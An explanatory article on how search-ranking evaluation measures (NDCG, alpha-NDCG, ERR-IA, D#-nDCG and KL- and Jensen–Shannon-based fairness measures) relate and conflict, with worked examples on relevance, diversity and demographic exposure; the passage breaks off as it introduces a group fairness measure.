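# Relevance, diversity and demographic fairness in ranked search results: how the measures relate and where they conflict

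## What relevance, diversity and demographic fairness mean in a ranked list

A search engine answers a query with a list of documents ranked by score, highest first. Evaluators can judge the list on relevance (whether the documents near the top answer the query), diversity (whether the list covers the different things a person might have wanted), and demographic fairness (whether demographic groups, such as women and men or the inhabitants of different regions, get a fair share of the attention that comes with a high rank). Researchers usually score relevance with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) and diversity with alpha-NDCG, a variant that gives less credit for repetition. A common choice for fairness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of proportions differs from another. Evaluators can compute all three measures on the same list, and a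 system that does well on one may do badly on another.

### How a system orders documents, and how people check the order

For each query, a retrieval system computes a score for each candidate document and sorts the documents by score. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (Ekstrand, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes the long-standing method, which turns the query and the document into lists of word weights and measures how similar the two lists are. Newer systems learn the scoring function from past clicks, purchases or ratings. When the collection is large, a fast first pass gathers candidates and a slower model then re-ranks them. Designers often add diversity or fairness during re-ranking, but *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) cites earlier work showing that re-ranking alone is unlikely to fully correct a first pass that unfairly favours some documents.

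The Probability Ranking Principle justifies sorting by estimated relevance. As long as users give less attention to each successive rank, placing the documents most likely to be relevant first gives users the greatest total benefit, because those documents then get the most attention. This argument is based only on benefits to users, and it assumes that the value of each document does not depend on the others in the list.

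Researchers evaluate a system's ranking with a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and relevance judgments. These judgments are labels for how well a document answers a query, given either as yes or no or on a graded scale. The best-known test collections come from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, where human assessors supply most of the labels. Anyone can then use the labels to score a new system without testing it on real users.

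Ekstrand and colleagues note that relevance labels have limits. An assessor can judge relevance for a plain factual query but not for a stranger's taste in music. Labels derived from behaviour can also be wrong, since a headline may satisfy a news reader who never clicks. A more important limit for diversity and fairness is that a relevance judgment concerns only one document and one query. It contains no information about whether the document repeats the one above it, who wrote it or who appears in it, so measuring diversity or fairness requires further labels.

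### Why a small difference in score can become a large difference in exposure

Attention falls quickly with rank. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which some of Google's result pages were secretly rearranged for college students. According to *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, one group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. The students showed what researchers call position bias, a strong preference for links near the top even when the text summaries there were less relevant, although they did look more carefully when the results got worse.

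Users mostly don't read the document at rank nine, but not everyone accepts the word "bias" for this. *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) models a person who knows that rank carries information about relevance. Inspecting each result takes her a little effort, so stopping early is a sensible choice. In this model, a more informative ranking concentrates attention further because users have better reason to trust the first result. They inspect fewer of the others, so the system collects less evidence that a lower result should be moved up.

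Exposure is the attention a document can expect because of its rank. In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) use six invented applicants for a software job to show how much exposure can differ from merit. An applicant's relevance in this example is the share of employers who would find the applicant suitable. The attention weight for each rank is 1/log(rank + 1), the same discount that NDCG uses.

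| Rank | Applicant | Relevance | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's relevance is 0.03 higher on average. Adding up the weights gives the men 64.5% of the exposure and the women 35.5%. Singh and Joachims put the women's shortfall at 30%, close to the 29-point gap between those shares; relative to the men's total, the women receive 45% less. Moving all three women above all three men would reverse the shares and, by the same weights, reduce the list's total value to employers by about 1%. The 0.03 difference may not reflect merit, since Singh and Joachims remark that it could come from 3% of employers being biased against women.

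Even when two documents are equally relevant, a ranked list has to place one above the other, as *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) observes. If the system always breaks the tie the same way, one document gets the better position in every search. The paper therefore recommends judging systems on a distribution of rankings, so that a system can vary the order from search to search and share exposure between the documents over time.

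The table assumes an attention curve that does not suit every page. According to *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026), eye-tracking studies of single-column web results consistently find that attention concentrates at the top left, but people favour the middle of the irregular grids in image search.

The number of clicks a result gets also depends on what else is on the page, which a discount based on rank alone leaves out. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a field experiment in which a browser extension hid Google's AI-written summaries from a random group of users. When a summary would have appeared at the top of the page, users made 0.60 clicks per search on ordinary results with it hidden and 0.32 with it showing. When it would have appeared lower down, hiding it made no difference. Google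 decides where the summaries go, so the two sets of queries may differ in other ways. With a summary at the top, the results at ranks one to three lost the most clicks. Over all searches that triggered a summary, the paper's April draft put the loss of clicks at 38%, and PPC Land (2026) gives 39.8% from the June revision.

### Whom each aim serves

Ranking by relevance suits a user with a known need. If someone wants the opening hours of a particular library, the best list has the right page on top, and the variety of the other results hardly matters.

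Diversity serves users whose need is ambiguous or who want several sides of a subject. Ekstrand and colleagues give the example of the query "python", which means one thing to a programmer and another to a herpetologist. Each meaning or aspect that a user might want is called a subtopic, or intent. Results are diversified because documents are not independent. If the first result didn't help, a near copy of it probably won't either, so the second place should go to something different. Singh and Joachims stress that diversification still serves the user. It differs from ranking purely by relevance in how it defines the user's benefit, but neither approach gives the documents, or the people behind them, any claim of their own.

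Demographic fairness serves the people whom the list ranks or represents, and through them society. A group is a set of documents, or of the people behind or described in them, that share an attribute such as gender or region. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish providers, who made the documents or offer themselves for hire, from subjects, who appear in them. Providers can lose income and reputation when their work ranks low. Subjects are often harmed by what other people come to believe about them. This difference affects which remedies work. Alternating between a list dominated by men and one dominated by women may be fair to providers over many searches, but each searcher still sees a lopsided picture of the subjects.

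Group fairness compares the total or average treatment that groups receive. Individual fairness requires that any two documents or people of similar relevance get similar exposure, whatever groups they belong to.

Measuring group fairness also requires a target distribution, the share of exposure that each group ought to receive, which the evaluator has to choose. Ekstrand and colleagues list several reasonable options: equal shares, the groups' shares among everyone who provides documents, their shares among the documents relevant to the query, or their shares in society at large. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025), for example, uses the shares among all documents that assessors judged relevant. This target depends on the assessors' judgments. If they undervalue one group's documents, the target will be too low for that group, and a ranking that matches it will look fair.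 Equal shares avoid this dependence but treat the groups as alike even where one has produced far fewer relevant documents. The right target can't be calculated, and the choice can change whether a ranking counts as fair.

### Coffee and physicists

Gao and Shah, in *Toward creating a fairer ranking in search engine results* (2020), use the top 20 Google results for "coffee health" to distinguish diversity from fairness. The list was diverse in the sense that it covered both the benefits and the harms of coffee. The results also gave different reasons and came from different sources, rather than repeating each other. But 17 emphasized benefits and 3 mentioned harms, while a target of equal exposure would have required 10 of each.

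Gao and Shah also consider a proportional target, for a reader who wants to know what most people say. If 70% of the discussion about coffee were favourable, 14 of the 20 results should be favourable, so a list with 17 would still have too many. That list would match the target exactly if 85% of the discussion were favourable.

Their version of exposure counts documents and ignores rank, so it overstates how much exposure this list gives to results on harms. Every result on the first page was about benefits, so the list is not diverse for a reader who stops there. The three results on harms were all between ranks 11 and 20. With the attention weights from the job example, they get between 10% and 12% of the exposure, not the 15% obtained by counting documents.

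Benefits and harms are topics, however, and no demographic group loses anything when articles on the harms of coffee rank low. For a demographic example, suppose a search for "physicists" returns 20 profiles, 17 of men and 3 of women, covering astrophysics, particle physics, materials and medical imaging. The list is diverse for someone curious about the breadth of physics, but measured against equal exposure for women and men, it is as lopsided as the coffee results, despite its range of research fields. Now suppose the list instead has ten women and ten men, well mixed from top to bottom, who all work on particle physics. The gender split is fine, but the list covers little of physics. Relevance judgments would not reveal either defect, because every profile on both lists is of a physicist.

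Singh and Joachims discuss a similar case, an image search for "CEO". People may treat the pictures as a rough sample of who holds the job, and research cited in their paper found that image results for occupations show gender bias and affect what people believe about those occupations. The target is again open to argument, and Ekstrand and colleagues ask whether the pictures should match the heads of the Fortune 500 companies, all chief executives, or the general population. They also warn against guessing gender from names or profile photographs to get group labels, because the guesses contain systematic errors and the method takes away people's control over how others classify them.

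Diversity can make a ranked list fairer, but it doesn't guarantee fairness. *Fairness and Diversity in Information Access Systems* (Porcaro, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) takes this position and explains it partly through the history of the measures. Early fairness metrics were developed in response to social problems, whereas widely used diversity indexes came from fields such as ecology and information theory, where they measured variety or entropy. Such an index shows how mixed a list is but doesn't identify which group has historically been left out.

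### Comparing measures with Kendall's tau

Researchers can test how closely two measures agree in practice by scoring a set of search systems with each measure and comparing the two resulting rankings of the systems. A common statistic for this comparison is Kendall's tau. Two measures agree on a pair of systems if both put the same one ahead. Tau is the number of pairs on which the measures agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed orders.

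Take three systems with invented scores, where higher is better in both columns:

| System | Relevance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.41 | 0.66 |

Ranking by relevance gives the order A, B, C, and ranking by fairness gives B, A, C. Two pairs (A and C, B and C) have the same order in both rankings and one pair (A and B) is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. If C's fairness score were 0.95, the fairness order would be C, B, A, all three pairs would be reversed, and tau would be −1.

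When two measures are weakly correlated, people who choose by different ones are likely to choose different systems. In the table, a team that cares only about relevance would deploy A, while a team that cares only about fairness would deploy B. When tau is zero, the two measures agree on half of all pairs of systems, so knowing which of two systems scores higher on relevance doesn't help you guess which is fairer.

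A strongly negative tau would suggest a trade-off, because it would mean that systems scoring higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other. A tau near zero is not evidence of one, since some systems can still do well on both measures and others badly on both. Tau also ignores the size of the differences between scores. A and B differ by only 0.04 on relevance, but their reversal counts as much as one between systems far apart, so a group of nearly tied systems can lower tau even when the measures don't seriously disagree.

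## How NDCG and alpha-NDCG are calculated

NDCG and alpha-NDCG both assign each document a gain, reduce the gain according to the document's rank, add up the reduced gains, and divide the total by the total for the best possible list. They differ in how they set the gain, which depends only on the document's relevance in NDCG but also on what the documents ranked above it have already covered in alpha-NDCG.

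### NDCG

Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) set out the calculation in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* because most tests at the time treated relevance as binary. TREC assessors accepted a document with a single sentence on the subject, so a system got as much credit for finding a marginal document as an excellent one. Järvelin and Kekäläinen wanted highly relevant documents to count for more, and any document to count for less the further down the ranking it appeared.

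In their example, the first five documents in the list have grades of 3, 2, 3, 0 and 0, on a scale from 0 to 3. The collection holds three documents of grade 3, three of grade 2 and four of grade 1, so the best possible list begins 3, 3, 3, 2, 2. The table uses the discount from the job-applicant example, which is now the usual one.

| Rank | Weight | Grade in the list | Grade × weight | Grade in the ideal list | Grade × weight |
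|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 3 | 3.000 | 3 | 3.000 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 2 | 1.262 | 3 | 1.893 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 3 | 1.500 | 3 | 1.500 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.861 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.774 |
| Total | | | 5.762 | | 8.028 |

The total for the actual list, 5.762, is its discounted cumulative gain (DCG). Dividing the DCG by the ideal total gives an NDCG of 0.72 at a cutoff of five, written NDCG@5. Researchers then average the scores over all queries.

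Published versions differ in the gain and the discount. In the table the gain is simply the grade, but many researchers use 2^grade − 1, which turns grades of 1, 2 and 3 into gains of 1, 3 and 7. One excellent document then counts as much as seven marginal ones instead of three. Järvelin and Kekäläinen's original discount divided by log₂(rank) from the second rank on. Since log₂(2) is 1, the top two positions had equal weight, and swapping their documents didn't change the score. On this list, either alternative changes the score by only about 0.01. The base of the logarithm doesn't matter in the newer version, because a different base multiplies both totals by the same constant.

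The ideal list draws on every relevant document known to assessors, including those the system missed, so a system can't get a high score by putting a poor selection in perfect order. But if a collection has only marginal documents on some subject, a list of them can still score 1. NDCG therefore measures how close a system came to the best available list, not how useful that list would be. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) mentions a study of web results in which DCG, the total before it is divided by the ideal list's total, tracked user satisfaction better than NDCG did, though the paper still uses the divided score.

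In NDCG, a document's contribution depends only on its own grade and rank, so an exact copy of the first result gets the full credit for rank two. Copies are common. Clarke and colleagues cite a finding that more than 17% of the documents in one TREC collection of government web pages essentially duplicated others.

### The penalty for repetition

Alpha-NDCG requires labels for subtopics. For each document, an assessor marks which subtopics it covers (Clarke and colleagues call them "nuggets", and allow them to be anything from a single fact to the home page of a particular organization). The document earns one point for each subtopic it covers, multiplied by 1 − alpha for every earlier document on the same subtopic:

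gain at rank k = sum, over the subtopics the document covers, of (1 − alpha)^(number of earlier documents on that subtopic)

With alpha at 0.5, the first document on a subtopic adds 1 to the gain, the second adds 0.5 and the third adds 0.25. The discount, the sum and the division are the same as in NDCG.

The factor accounts for possible errors in the labels. Alpha is the probability that a document an assessor marks as covering a subtopic really does cover it. A user who has read one such document has a 1 − alpha chance of not having found what she wanted, in which case another would still help her. After two documents the chance is (1 − alpha)². Clarke and colleagues use this to derive the probability that the next document gives the user something new on at least one subtopic, then simplify the expression to a sum and drop a constant that affects every document equally. For part of their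 labelling they used automatic patterns that were right 36% of the time, which they suggest would make alpha 0.36.

Later researchers mostly treat alpha as a setting for how strongly to penalize repetition, and leave it at 0.5. *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Spina and colleagues, 2021) uses 0.5 in a study of searches for arguments on controversial questions, where the two subtopics are the arguments for and against.

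Clarke and colleagues use the example of a search for "Norwegian Cruise Lines" in a collection of newspaper articles, with six questions about the company as subtopics. The first article answers two questions. The second and third both answer the same one of those two and no others. With alpha set to 0.5, the three articles have gains of 2, 0.5 and 0.25, while the first three in the best possible list have gains of 2, 2 and 1. The score falls from 1 after one document to 0.710 after two and 0.649 after three. It later rises because the fifth article answers two new questions and the seventh answers another, and the same arithmetic gives 0.88 after eight documents.

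Setting alpha to 0 removes the penalty, since every repeat is multiplied by 1. The cruise list then scores 0.83 after three documents instead of 0.65. The measure becomes ordinary NDCG, with the number of subtopics a document covers as its grade. That number can differ from the grade an assessor would give the document as a whole, so if a study reports both NDCG and alpha-NDCG, the two may differ in their relevance labels as well as in the penalty.

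The penalty can change which system scores higher. Clarke and colleagues tested pseudo-relevance feedback, in which the system assumes its first results are relevant and searches again using words from them. They ran 75 queries with and without it. At alpha = 0, feedback brought the usual improvement, which was statistically significant at most cutoffs. At 0.5 the improvement disappeared, and at higher values the system with feedback scored slightly worse, though not significantly. Feedback finds more documents like the ones already at the top, and those documents tend to repeat one another.

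Clarke and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the formula. It treats a user's interest in each subtopic as independent of their interest in the others, which is wrong for an ambiguous query. Someone who types "UPS" to track a parcel has no use for facts about uninterruptible power supplies. If assessors listed ten subtopics for power supplies and two for parcels, a document about power supplies could score far higher than the few users who want it would justify. The formula also gives less credit for repeated information, even though a second source may give a reader more confidence in the first.

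### Why the ideal list is hard to find

An evaluator finds the ideal list for NDCG by sorting the documents by grade. Sorting doesn't work for alpha-NDCG, because each document's gain depends on which others come before it. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the exact ideal is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses the vertex cover problem, which is to choose the fewest points in a network that touch every line. If each point is a document and each line is a subtopic that exactly two documents cover, an ideal list with alpha set to 1 solves this problem.

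Evaluators therefore build the list greedily. They put the document with the highest gain first, recalculate the gains of the rest, and repeat. This method can fail even without ties between documents, although Clarke and colleagues attribute its errors to ties. Suppose there are three documents and alpha is 1, so repeated subtopics earn nothing. P covers subtopics 1, 2, 3 and 4, Q covers 1, 2 and 5, and R covers 3, 4 and 6. The greedy method puts P first for 4 points, and either remaining document adds only one new subtopic, for a total of 4 + 0.631 = 4.631. Showing Q and R instead covers all six subtopics and earns 3 + 3 × 0.631 = 4.893. A system that returned Q and R would therefore score 1.06, above the intended maximum of 1, and Clarke and colleagues would credit it with an ideal result.

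Such cases seem to be uncommon. *Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2015) reports an analysis in which dividing by the greedy ideal agreed with dividing by the exact ideal 93% of the time on real data and 85% of the time on simulated data.

When every document covers just one subtopic, the greedy list is optimal. Successive documents on each subtopic then have gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so taking the largest available gain at each step puts the largest gains at the highest ranks. *Diversifying Search Results* (Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2009) proves the same for a related goal, maximizing the probability that an average user finds at least one useful result.

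### Three lists from the same eight documents

Suppose eight documents are equally relevant to a query. Four are about subtopic x and four about subtopic y. Within each subtopic, two documents come from group A and two from group B, so there are two each of xA, xB, yA and yB. The system shows four documents, and three possible lists are:

| | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | NDCG | Alpha-NDCG |
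|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | xA | yA | xA | yA | 1 | 1 |
| List 2 | xA | xB | xB | xA | 1 | 0.713 |
| List 3 | xA | yB | xB | yA | 1 | 1 |

NDCG is 1 for all of the lists. Every document has a gain of 1, so each list has a DCG of 1 + 0.631 + 0.5 + 0.431 = 2.562, the same as the ideal list. Any four of the eight documents, in any order, would get the same score.

For alpha-NDCG, with alpha at 0.5, lists 1 and 3 have the same gains because both alternate between x and y:

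| Rank | Weight | Gain, lists 1 and 3 | Gain × weight | Gain, list 2 | Gain × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 1 | 0.631 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 0.5 | 0.215 | 0.125 | 0.054 |
| Total | | | 2.096 | | 1.494 |

Each document here covers one subtopic, so the greedy method finds a truly ideal ranking. That ranking has gains of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the same as lists 1 and 3, so both lists score 1. List 2 scores 1.494 / 2.096 = 0.713.

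List 2 scores 0.713 at alpha = 0.5 even though it leaves out half the subject. Its first document on x earns full marks whatever the value of alpha, and it does so at the rank with the greatest weight. The list scores 0.83 with alpha at 0.25, 0.62 with alpha at 0.9, and 0.61 even with alpha at 1. Replacing its last document with one on y would raise its score at alpha = 0.5 to 0.893. A list that ignores a subtopic completely may therefore have an alpha-NDCG of 0.7 or 0.8, and the score is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest score possible.

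Lists 1 and 3 get the same scores on both measures, even though list 1 has no document from group B. Neither calculation uses group labels, so distinguishing the two lists requires a measure that does, such as KL divergence.

### ERR-IA and D#-nDCG

Some studies of fairness and diversity use other diversity measures, mainly because the original alpha-NDCG doesn't account for how many users want each subtopic, or for how well a document covers a subtopic rather than just whether it does.

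Agrawal and colleagues proposed a general method in which an evaluator scores the list once for each subtopic, using only that subtopic's relevance labels, and then averages the scores, weighting each by the share of users who want that subtopic. Measures calculated this way are called intent-aware, and their names end in -IA.

The intent-aware version of DCG can score a redundant list above a diverse one. *Intent-based diversification of web search results* (Chapelle, Ji and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates this with three subtopics wanted by 40%, 30% and 30% of users. A list of three excellent documents on the most popular subtopic scores 5.97, while a list with one excellent document on each subtopic scores 5.17. This happens because the measure averages plain DCG over the subtopics, and plain DCG doesn't reduce a document's credit when earlier documents cover the same subtopic.

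ERR-IA does have diminishing returns. It averages expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which models a user who reads down the list and stops at the first document that satisfies her. A document of grade r satisfies her with probability (2^r − 1) / 2^(top grade), and stopping at rank k is worth 1/k. A document therefore adds little if those above it have probably satisfied her. In the example with three subtopics, ERR-IA scores the varied list higher, at 0.284 to 0.243. Chapelle and colleagues also compared the measures with Yahoo search logs for 406 queries. The correlation with the share of searches that led to at least one click was 0.326 for ERR-IA and 0.276 for the intent-aware DCG. The difference is significant, though neither correlation is strong.

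ERR-IA is closely related to alpha-NDCG. Chapelle and colleagues show that it becomes alpha-DCG (the total before division by the ideal), up to a constant, after replacing 1/k with the logarithmic discount, fixing the chance of satisfaction at alpha, and giving every subtopic equal weight. Changing the weights can change which list scores higher. In the eight-document example, with relevance marked only as yes or no and half of users wanting each subtopic, ERR-IA is 0.448 for lists 1 and 3 and 0.341 for list 2. If 90% of users want x, list 2 scores higher, by 0.614 to 0.556. The order switches when the share wanting x passes about 76%. This may suit some purposes, since a list entirely about x may well satisfy more people, but Sakai (2013), in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents*, lists as a limitation that intent-aware measures tend to favour undiversified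 systems focused on popular subtopics.

*Evaluating Diversified Search Results Using Per-Intent Graded Relevance* (Sakai and Song, 2011) presents D#-nDCG, which averages a coverage score and a relevance score. The coverage score is subtopic recall, the share of subtopics that appear anywhere in the list. The relevance score, D-nDCG, is ordinary NDCG with a different gain. To compute a document's gain, an evaluator multiplies its grade for each subtopic by the share of users who want that subtopic, then adds up the results. A document's gain does not depend on the documents ranked above it, so sorting documents by gain produces the ideal list.

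Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022) point out in *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group* that D-nDCG is the same as NDCG if subtopics are equally popular and no document covers more than one. All three lists therefore have a D-nDCG of 1. Subtopic recall is 1 for lists 1 and 3 and 0.5 for list 2, so D#-nDCG is 1 for lists 1 and 3 and 0.75 for list 2. A list with three documents on x and then one on y would also have a D#-nDCG of 1, but its alpha-NDCG would be 0.893. D#-nDCG gives good documents full credit however often the list has already covered their subtopic. Its designers considered alpha-NDCG's penalty for repetition a double discount, because the rank discount already reduces the value of later documents.

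Sakai suggests that each approach suits a different kind of search. People looking for one particular page gain nothing from a second, so the alpha-NDCG penalty makes sense for them. People gathering information can use several pages on the same subtopic, so D#-nDCG suits them better. He cites a study of one search engine in which over 80% of queries were informational and about 10% were for a particular page. In his tests, D#-nDCG also agreed with simple measures of diversity and relevance significantly more often than alpha-NDCG did, but half of D#-nDCG is a simple measure of diversity, so some of that agreement is expected.

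Experiments with users don't show that one measure is clearly best. Santos and colleagues describe a test in which 296 people recruited online chose between pairs of result lists from TREC. Several diversity measures predicted these choices well, and the measures did not differ significantly. Sakai and colleagues cite later work in which D#-nDCG matched people's preferences between result pages better than intent-aware measures did.

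## How KL divergence measures the exposure of groups

Exposure divergence is the KL divergence between the groups' actual and target shares of exposure, and it is 0 when they match. Because it uses group labels, it can distinguish list 1 from list 3.

### Exposure divergence

An evaluator divides each group's share of exposure by its target share and takes the logarithm of the ratio. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, with each group weighted by the exposure it received:

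exposure divergence = sum, over the groups, of (share received) × log₂(share received / target share)

Base-2 logarithms give the KL divergence in bits. Many papers use natural logarithms, which make every value about 0.69 times as large. A group with more exposure than its target adds a positive term and a group with less adds a negative one, but the total never falls below 0.

Suppose groups A and B should each get half the exposure. List 1 shows only documents from A, so its divergence is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. Lists 2 and 3 show the groups in the order A, B, B, A. With the same attention weights as before, A gets 1.000 + 0.431 = 1.431 and B gets 0.631 + 0.500 = 1.131, or 55.9% and 44.1% of the total. The divergence is 0.559 × log₂(0.559 / 0.5) + 0.441 × log₂(0.441 / 0.5), which is 0.089 − 0.079 = 0.010 bits. List 2 has this low divergence even though it leaves out subtopic y, because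 the calculation ignores subtopics.

When the target is an equal split between two groups, a 60–40 split of exposure gives a KL divergence of 0.03 bits, 70–30 gives 0.12, 80–20 gives 0.28 and 90–10 gives 0.53. Close to the target, the divergence grows with the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the score to about a quarter. Even a score of 0.03, against a maximum of 1, means that one group gets 50% more exposure than the other.

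### Prefix divergence

Other measures count group members from the top of the list down. Yang and Stoyanovich (2016) proposed one called rKL in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*. It uses KL divergence to compare the groups' shares of the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on with their shares of the whole ranking. It gives less weight to the values at later cutoffs, adds them up, and divides by the largest total possible for that number of items and that mix of groups.

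Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, adapted this for LinkedIn's search for job candidates. Their version, NDKL, stops at every rank and uses a target that the evaluator chooses. It divides by the sum of the discount weights, so the result is a weighted average. For the order A, B, B, A and an equal target, the calculation is:

| Results so far | Share of A | KL divergence (bits) | Weight | Divergence × weight |
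|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| A, B | 1/2 | 0 | 0.631 | 0 |
| A, B, B | 1/3 | 0.082 | 0.500 | 0.041 |
| A, B, B, A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.431 | 0 |
| Total | | | 2.562 | 1.041 |

The NDKL of A, B, B, A is 1.041 / 2.562 = 0.41 bits, or 0.28 with the natural logarithms that Geyik and colleagues use. That is two fifths of the 1 bit that List 1 scores with nobody from group B, yet exposure divergence puts A, B, B, A almost exactly on target. People call both measures KL fairness, but they average at different points. Exposure divergence adds up each group's attention over the whole list before comparing it with the target, so B's places at ranks two and three make up for A's place at rank one. NDKL compares the groups with the target at every rank and then averages the results, so the imbalance at rank one stays in the score.

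Nearly all of the 0.41 arises because a single result can't be half A and half B. No order of four results can score lower. The lowest possible score falls to about 0.23 for ten results and 0.05 for a hundred, so NDKL scores for lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

The score also depends on how a measure scales its total. If the measure stopped at every rank but scaled the total as Yang and Stoyanovich do, A, B, B, A would score 0.62, because the worst order of two As and two Bs has a total of 1.672. The original rKL has no stop before rank 10, so it cannot assess a list of four. Raj and Ekstrand (2020) point out in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* that rKL treats any list with fewer than ten labelled results as perfectly fair.

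KL divergence can also make a gap look less serious, because it grows roughly with the square of the difference in shares. Yang and Stoyanovich ranked nearly 7,000 criminal defendants by number of prior arrests and compared black defendants with everyone else. Their measure rND, which uses the plain difference in shares, was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. rKL, which uses KL divergence at the same cutoffs, was 0.04, close to the square of 0.23.

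Geyik and colleagues also define Skew, the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the top k to its target share. If men should make up 40% of the results but hold 20 of the top 100 places, their Skew is ln(0.2 / 0.4) = −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3, the base-10 value.) Women, with 80 places instead of 60, have a Skew of 0.29. MinSkew and MaxSkew are the lowest and highest values among the groups. The KL divergence for the top 100 is the average of the groups' Skew values weighted by the shares they received, which is 0.09 in this example.

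Averaging removes information about which group is disadvantaged. The ranking B, A, A, B has the same NDKL and exposure divergence as A, B, B, A, so evaluators need Skew or the groups' shares to see which group is ahead.

### Missing groups and the order of the two distributions

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The formula above puts the exposure first, just as rKL and NDKL put the achieved shares first, but an evaluator could put the target first. For A, B, B, A, both orders give 0.010. For list 1, putting the target first makes the divergence infinite, because the formula then divides by group B's share of the exposure, which is zero.

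Adding a small number to the zero, which is called smoothing, makes the score finite, but the score then depends on the number chosen. List 1 would score 2.3 bits if B's share were set to 0.01, 4.0 bits at 0.001, and 9.0 bits at 0.000001. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) add a trillionth of the average exposure to every provider's exposure in a recommender system, and warn that one of their measures is sensitive to this constant when many providers get no exposure.

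That measure is the same as KL divergence with an equal target placed first, and another measure in their study is the same but with the exposure placed first. Their results show that the order can change which method scores as fairer. In a test on beer reviews, where the providers were breweries, the re-ranking method FairRec was fairer than another, ElasticRank, with the target first (0.89 against 1.22), but ElasticRank was slightly fairer with the exposure first (0.89 against 0.93).

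Putting the exposure first avoids infinite scores for missing groups, but it can make the exclusion of a small group look trivial. If a group should get 1% of the exposure and gets none, the divergence is log₂(1 / 0.99), or 0.0145 bits, which is barely worse than the divergence for the ranking A, B, B, A. MinSkew would be minus infinity, which would at least make the exclusion obvious.

If the same small group instead filled the whole list, the divergence would be 6.6 bits. In an average over queries, that one list would outweigh more than 600 lists like A, B, B, A combined. If the group's target is exactly zero, any exposure for the group makes the divergence infinite.

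### The attention model

Exposure divergence also depends on how quickly the evaluator thinks attention falls. The table gives the results for A, B, B, A under four models:

| Attention model | A's share of exposure | Exposure divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual discount, 1/log₂(rank + 1) | 55.9% | 0.010 |
| Discount with equal weight for ranks one and two | 47.9% | 0.001 |
| 85% of readers continue after each result | 50.7% | 0.0001 |
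| Half of readers continue after each result | 60.0% | 0.029 |

The second model comes from *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023). The track's task was to find Wikipedia articles for editors to improve, while giving fair exposure to articles about different groups. Under this model's discount, group B gets slightly more exposure than group A, although A has the first place. List 1 scores 1 bit whichever model is used, so the choice of model matters most for lists that are already fairly balanced.

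Sakai and colleagues cite researchers who think the logarithmic discount gives too much weight to low ranks. They themselves prefer the reader model from ERR, in which exposure depends on relevance as well as rank.

### Documents in several groups

A Wikipedia article may concern several regions, or a document's group label may be uncertain. In either case, evaluators can divide the document's exposure among the groups without changing the divergence formula. For example, if the author has a 70% chance of being a woman, 0.7 of the document's attention weight goes to women and 0.3 to men.

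Combinations of attributes are harder to handle. Suppose half the exposure in a list goes to women from one region and half to men from another. Gender and region are each balanced, but women from the second region and men from the first are missing. The divergence from a target of a quarter for each combination is 1 bit.

Counting combinations of attributes finds this gap, but the number of combinations grows quickly as attributes are added. The TREC track combined nine attributes, including gender, occupation and an article's popularity, into over 11 million combinations, so a list of 500 articles leaves nearly all of them empty. Sakai and colleagues score each attribute separately and average the scores, which keeps the calculation manageable but would not detect the absent women and men in the example.

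### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Sakai and colleagues reject KL divergence because it has no upper limit and can require division by zero when a target share is zero, as can easily happen with combined attributes. They instead use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the achieved shares and the target shares from the midpoint between them. The midpoint is zero only where both shares are zero, so the calculation never divides a positive share by zero. Swapping the achieved and target shares doesn't change the result, which cannot exceed 1 bit.

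The TREC track's measure, attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between group exposure and the target. For list 1, which has nobody from group B, the midpoint is 75–25, the divergence is 0.311, and AWRF is still 0.689. Leaving out a group with a 1% target would give 0.995, so Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't solve the problem of small groups either.

Sakai and colleagues' measure, group fairness (GF), works through the list one rank at a time, as NDKL does:

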